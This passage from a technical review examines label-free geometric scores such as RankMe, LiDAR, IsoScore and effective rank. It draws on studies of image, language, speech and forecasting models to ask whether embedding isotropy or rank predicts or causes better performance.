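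Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image networks on ImageNet with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. The methods included SimCLR; VICReg, which penalises low variance and correlations between outputs; and DINO, which trains a network to match the soft cluster assignments of a slowly updated copy. In nine comparisons, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and selected a run either by RankMe or by its accuracy on labelled ImageNet images.

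At the projector's output, the runs chosen with RankMe were on average 0.3 points less accurate on ImageNet than those chosen with labels, and 1.3 points less accurate in the worst case. On the other ten datasets, the average difference was 0.2 points, but individual results ranged from 3.0 points worse to 1.7 points better. At the encoder's output, the average gap was also below half a point.

These are good results for a score that uses no labels, but the tests favoured it. Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank, such as SimCLR's temperature. When only one setting varies, the others can also stay at previously tuned values.

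The RankMe paper describes high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Some networks with the maximum rank performed badly, and the best VICReg network on a dataset of car photographs did not have the highest rank. For training on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the projector had 8,192 outputs but only 2,048 input dimensions, so the paper set a limit on the rank it would accept instead of simply taking the maximum. It also advises against using RankMe to compare different methods.

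### When noise raises the rank

*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network can raise the effective rank of its embeddings by adding noise. If we fill the 96 empty dimensions of the partial set with random numbers that have the same variance as the other 32 dimensions, the effective rank rises from 32 to 128 and IsoScore rises from 0.24 to 1. The embeddings still contain no new information about the images.

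LiDAR avoids this by checking which differences between images persist across views. It treats each image as its own class and works as follows:

1. Make several views of each image and compute their embeddings.
2. Compute $\Sigma_b$, the covariance matrix of the images' mean embeddings.
3. Compute $\Sigma_w$, the average covariance of the views around their own image's mean, and add a small multiple of the identity so that it has an inverse.
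4. Form $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$, which measures the variation between images relative to the variation between views.
5. Take the effective rank of this matrix from its eigenvalues.

If the noise is new for every view, it averages out of the image means and adds nothing to $\Sigma_b$. The example's score stays at about 32, provided the views vary evenly in the original dimensions. LiDAR would not detect an arbitrary code that stayed the same across all views of an image, because such a code distinguishes images.

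Thilak and colleagues recorded the accuracy of the network that each score ranked highest. They also compared the scores by Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often a score puts two networks in the same order as their accuracy. A $\tau$ of 0 means that half the pairs are in the right order, 0.8 means 90%, and 1 means all of them. In the table, "RankMe, altered" is RankMe computed on views altered the same way as in training. Like I-JEPA, data2vec predicts embeddings of masked inputs.

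| Method | $\tau$, RankMe | $\tau$, RankMe, altered | $\tau$, LiDAR | Best accuracy | RankMe's choice | LiDAR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 59.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 60.4% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| I-JEPA, one setting varied | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 70.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 69.0% | 53.4% | 61.2% |

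Selecting by LiDAR gave the better network in every row. A high $\tau$ does not guarantee a good choice, because a score can order most networks correctly and still be wrong about which is best. In the last row, RankMe on altered views had the highest $\tau$, 0.90, but the network it ranked first had 53.4% accuracy, almost 16 points below the best.

During I-JEPA training, effective rank rises early and then drops quickly, while accuracy peaks much later, so stopping at the maximum rank would end training too soon. LiDAR starts low and rises more closely in step with accuracy.

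Across 32 VICReg runs, $\tau$ was 0.21 for RankMe and 0.81 for LiDAR. The comparison is not entirely fair to RankMe, which was designed for the projector's output, because both scores were computed at the encoder's. LiDAR performed much worse at VICReg's projector output, and finding out which layer to use required labels. Thilak and colleagues also report some negative correlations with accuracy for high-dimensional embeddings.

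LiDAR measures how many directions distinguish images reliably, however much variance each direction has, so its success is not evidence for isotropy. Applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings changes $\Sigma_b$ and $\Sigma_w$ together and leaves the eigenvalues in step 5 the same, apart from the effect of the small added term. Such a map can move IsoScore from 1 to nearly 0.

### The study of 108 language models

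Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether geometric scores predict performance when training settings vary widely. They trained 108 small language models in the style of OLMo, an open model family. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding word embeddings, with 18 versions of each size. The versions differed in the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens), the batch size (32 to 512), the learning rate, how far the learning rate fell by the end of training, and the weight decay (0.01 to 0.5), a penalty that shrinks the weights.

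They studied the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each of 50,304 tokens, and the last-layer state for the final token of each text. Neither comes from a contrastive encoder, so the results do not test RankMe as Garrido and colleagues use it, but they do show how training settings can produce a correlation between rank and performance.

The next table gives the rank correlation between each score and the loss on text like the training data. A negative number means a higher score goes with a lower, better loss. The last column gives the correlation after adjusting for the training settings.

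| Score | Correlation with loss | After adjusting for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix, effective rank | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Output matrix, average cosine | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Output matrix, partition score | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Last-layer states, effective rank | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Last-layer states, average cosine | 0.39 | −0.03 |

The best models usually had an output matrix with a high effective rank, but the rank did not determine the loss. The effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among models with 4 million parameters and a loss around 6.5. Adding any one of the scores to predictions based on model size, compute and the number of tokens explained at most another 3% of the variation in loss.

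Training settings often moved the rank and the loss in different ways:

| Change in training | Effective rank of the output matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | rises |
| More training text | rises | falls |

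Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because common words dominate each update and push many rows in similar directions. They attribute part of the overall correlation to the amount of training text, since more text improved both rank and loss. But they also used larger batches with more text, to keep the number of steps similar, so some of the rise in rank may come from batch size.

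The partition score stayed close to 0.5 for most models, however well they performed, and fell mainly when weight decay was weak. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that weak decay lets the vectors concentrate in a few directions. Vector length is probably another reason, because weight decay shortens the vectors, which raises the score even if the shape of the cloud does not change. These vectors can vary in length, so the score's narrow range here is a separate matter from its narrow range on unit-length embeddings.

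They also tested IsoScore, which had a correlation of −0.28 with loss and 0.02 after adjustment. (The same analysis puts the adjusted correlation for effective rank at −0.26 instead of −0.13, which is still weak.) Their appendix describes IsoScore as one minus a normalised divergence from uniformity:

$$1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln d}=\frac{\ln(\text{effective rank of the covariance matrix})}{\ln d}.$$

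Rudman and colleagues defined IsoScore as a rescaled participation ratio, which gives different values from the appendix's formula. The partial set scores 0.24 by the original definition and 0.71 by the appendix's formula.

The published scores may still come from the original formula. One model with 384 dimensions has an IsoScore of 0.08, which would mean a covariance effective rank of only 1.6 by the appendix's formula. Kulkarni and colleagues report an effective rank of 286 for the same matrix. They compute it from singular values, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

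In the same study, Pythia-14M, a small model from another family, got worse late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. An OLMo model with almost the same configuration had neither problem. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained that OLMo model on less text with smaller batches, its rank gradually fell very low, but the loss did not rise. A sudden drop in rank may therefore be worth investigating, but a low rank is not a good reason to stop training.

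Low rank did coincide with one weakness, sensitivity to rounding. The 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay had good losses, but these got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the models' weights to save memory.

### Comparing layers, datasets and methods

In speech models, whether higher isotropy goes with better performance can depend on the task, even within a single network. Mohamed and colleagues compared the IsoScore of each layer in six self-supervised speech models with how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds and speakers from that layer. In two of the models, HuBERT and WavLM, higher isotropy went with better recognition of speech sounds but worse recognition of speakers. An untrained HuBERT had IsoScores similar to those of the trained models.

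Mohamed and colleagues found a much stronger relationship when they averaged the embeddings of each of 39 speech sounds and measured the isotropy of those averages. That isotropy had a rank correlation with accuracy on speech sounds of 0.69 to 0.90 within each trained model and 0.94 over all the data. This is unsurprising, because classes are easier to separate when their averages are evenly spread. But computing the averages requires labels, and the same measure applied to speakers predicted speaker recognition in only two of the six models.

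The strongest claim in favour of isotropy comes from time-series forecasting. In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a property of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two models can therefore have the same training loss but different scores, and a later task that uses the scores directly may work with only one of them. If the partition function (the sum of the exponentiated scores, which softmax divides by) is constant, the scores equal the log-probabilities plus a fixed number, which removes the ambiguity.

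This is a reason to want a constant partition function, but other things besides isotropy affect the partition score. Shelim and colleagues tested five transformer models on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets and concluded that isotropy strongly influences forecasting performance. In their experiments, isotropy changed with the data's subject, input length, noise level and model design, all of which can affect forecasts directly. A noisy series, for example, is harder to predict whatever the embeddings look like, so the correlation does not establish that isotropy improved the forecasts.

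Batch size causes a similar problem in comparisons between image methods. Almpanakis and Kreshuk compared their method, IConE, with seven others on medical images, using batches of 1 to 64. Effective rank and accuracy were strongly correlated on three-dimensional scans. But small batches make most of these methods less accurate and more prone to collapse, which would produce a correlation even if rank had no effect on accuracy.

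On two-dimensional images, IConE had the highest RankMe and LiDAR scores at every batch size, yet VICReg was more accurate at the larger ones. IConE stores a vector for every training image, pushes these vectors apart and trains the encoder to match them. This optimises for spread more directly than the other methods, so IConE's high scores are a poor basis for comparing it with them. Thilak and colleagues also warn against comparing LiDAR between methods, because each method makes its views differently.

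### Does raising isotropy improve performance?

Whitening does not change the predictions of a linear model with no penalty on large weights, so isotropy by itself cannot improve them. Any effect must come from how a later method uses the embeddings or from changes in the information they contain.

The adjusted correlations in the language-model study cannot rule out an effect of rank, because if batch size changed the loss by changing the rank, adjusting for batch size would hide that effect. The cases in which rank rose and performance got worse are better evidence, because they show that a higher rank does not guarantee better performance. Kulkarni and colleagues call effective rank a symptom of training and recommend experiments that change it directly.

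De Melo Costa and colleagues came closer to such an experiment. They changed the JEPA's predictor so that each part of its input initially attends mostly to itself, a design they call ResidualPred. They compared it with SIGReg, the penalty used in LeJEPA, in short ImageNet runs with five random seeds each.

| Version of I-JEPA | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 107 | 25.2% |
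| With SIGReg | 186 | 29.2% |
| With ResidualPred | 189 | 31.7% |
| With both | 207 | 32.2% |

Both changes raised rank and accuracy, which supports the view that preventing collapse helps. But SIGReg and ResidualPred gave almost the same rank, while their accuracies differed by 2.5 points. Adding SIGReg to ResidualPred raised the rank by another 18 but accuracy by only half a point. Each change also affects how the network learns, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of rank on accuracy.

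I-STAR changed isotropy more directly, and increasing it during fine-tuning generally lowered performance. This is compatible with the I-JEPA result. In those short runs, the standard I-JEPA's embeddings varied little in many directions, and performance improved when the model used more of them. The language models in the I-STAR experiments were already pretrained and had labels for their task, so they had less to gain.
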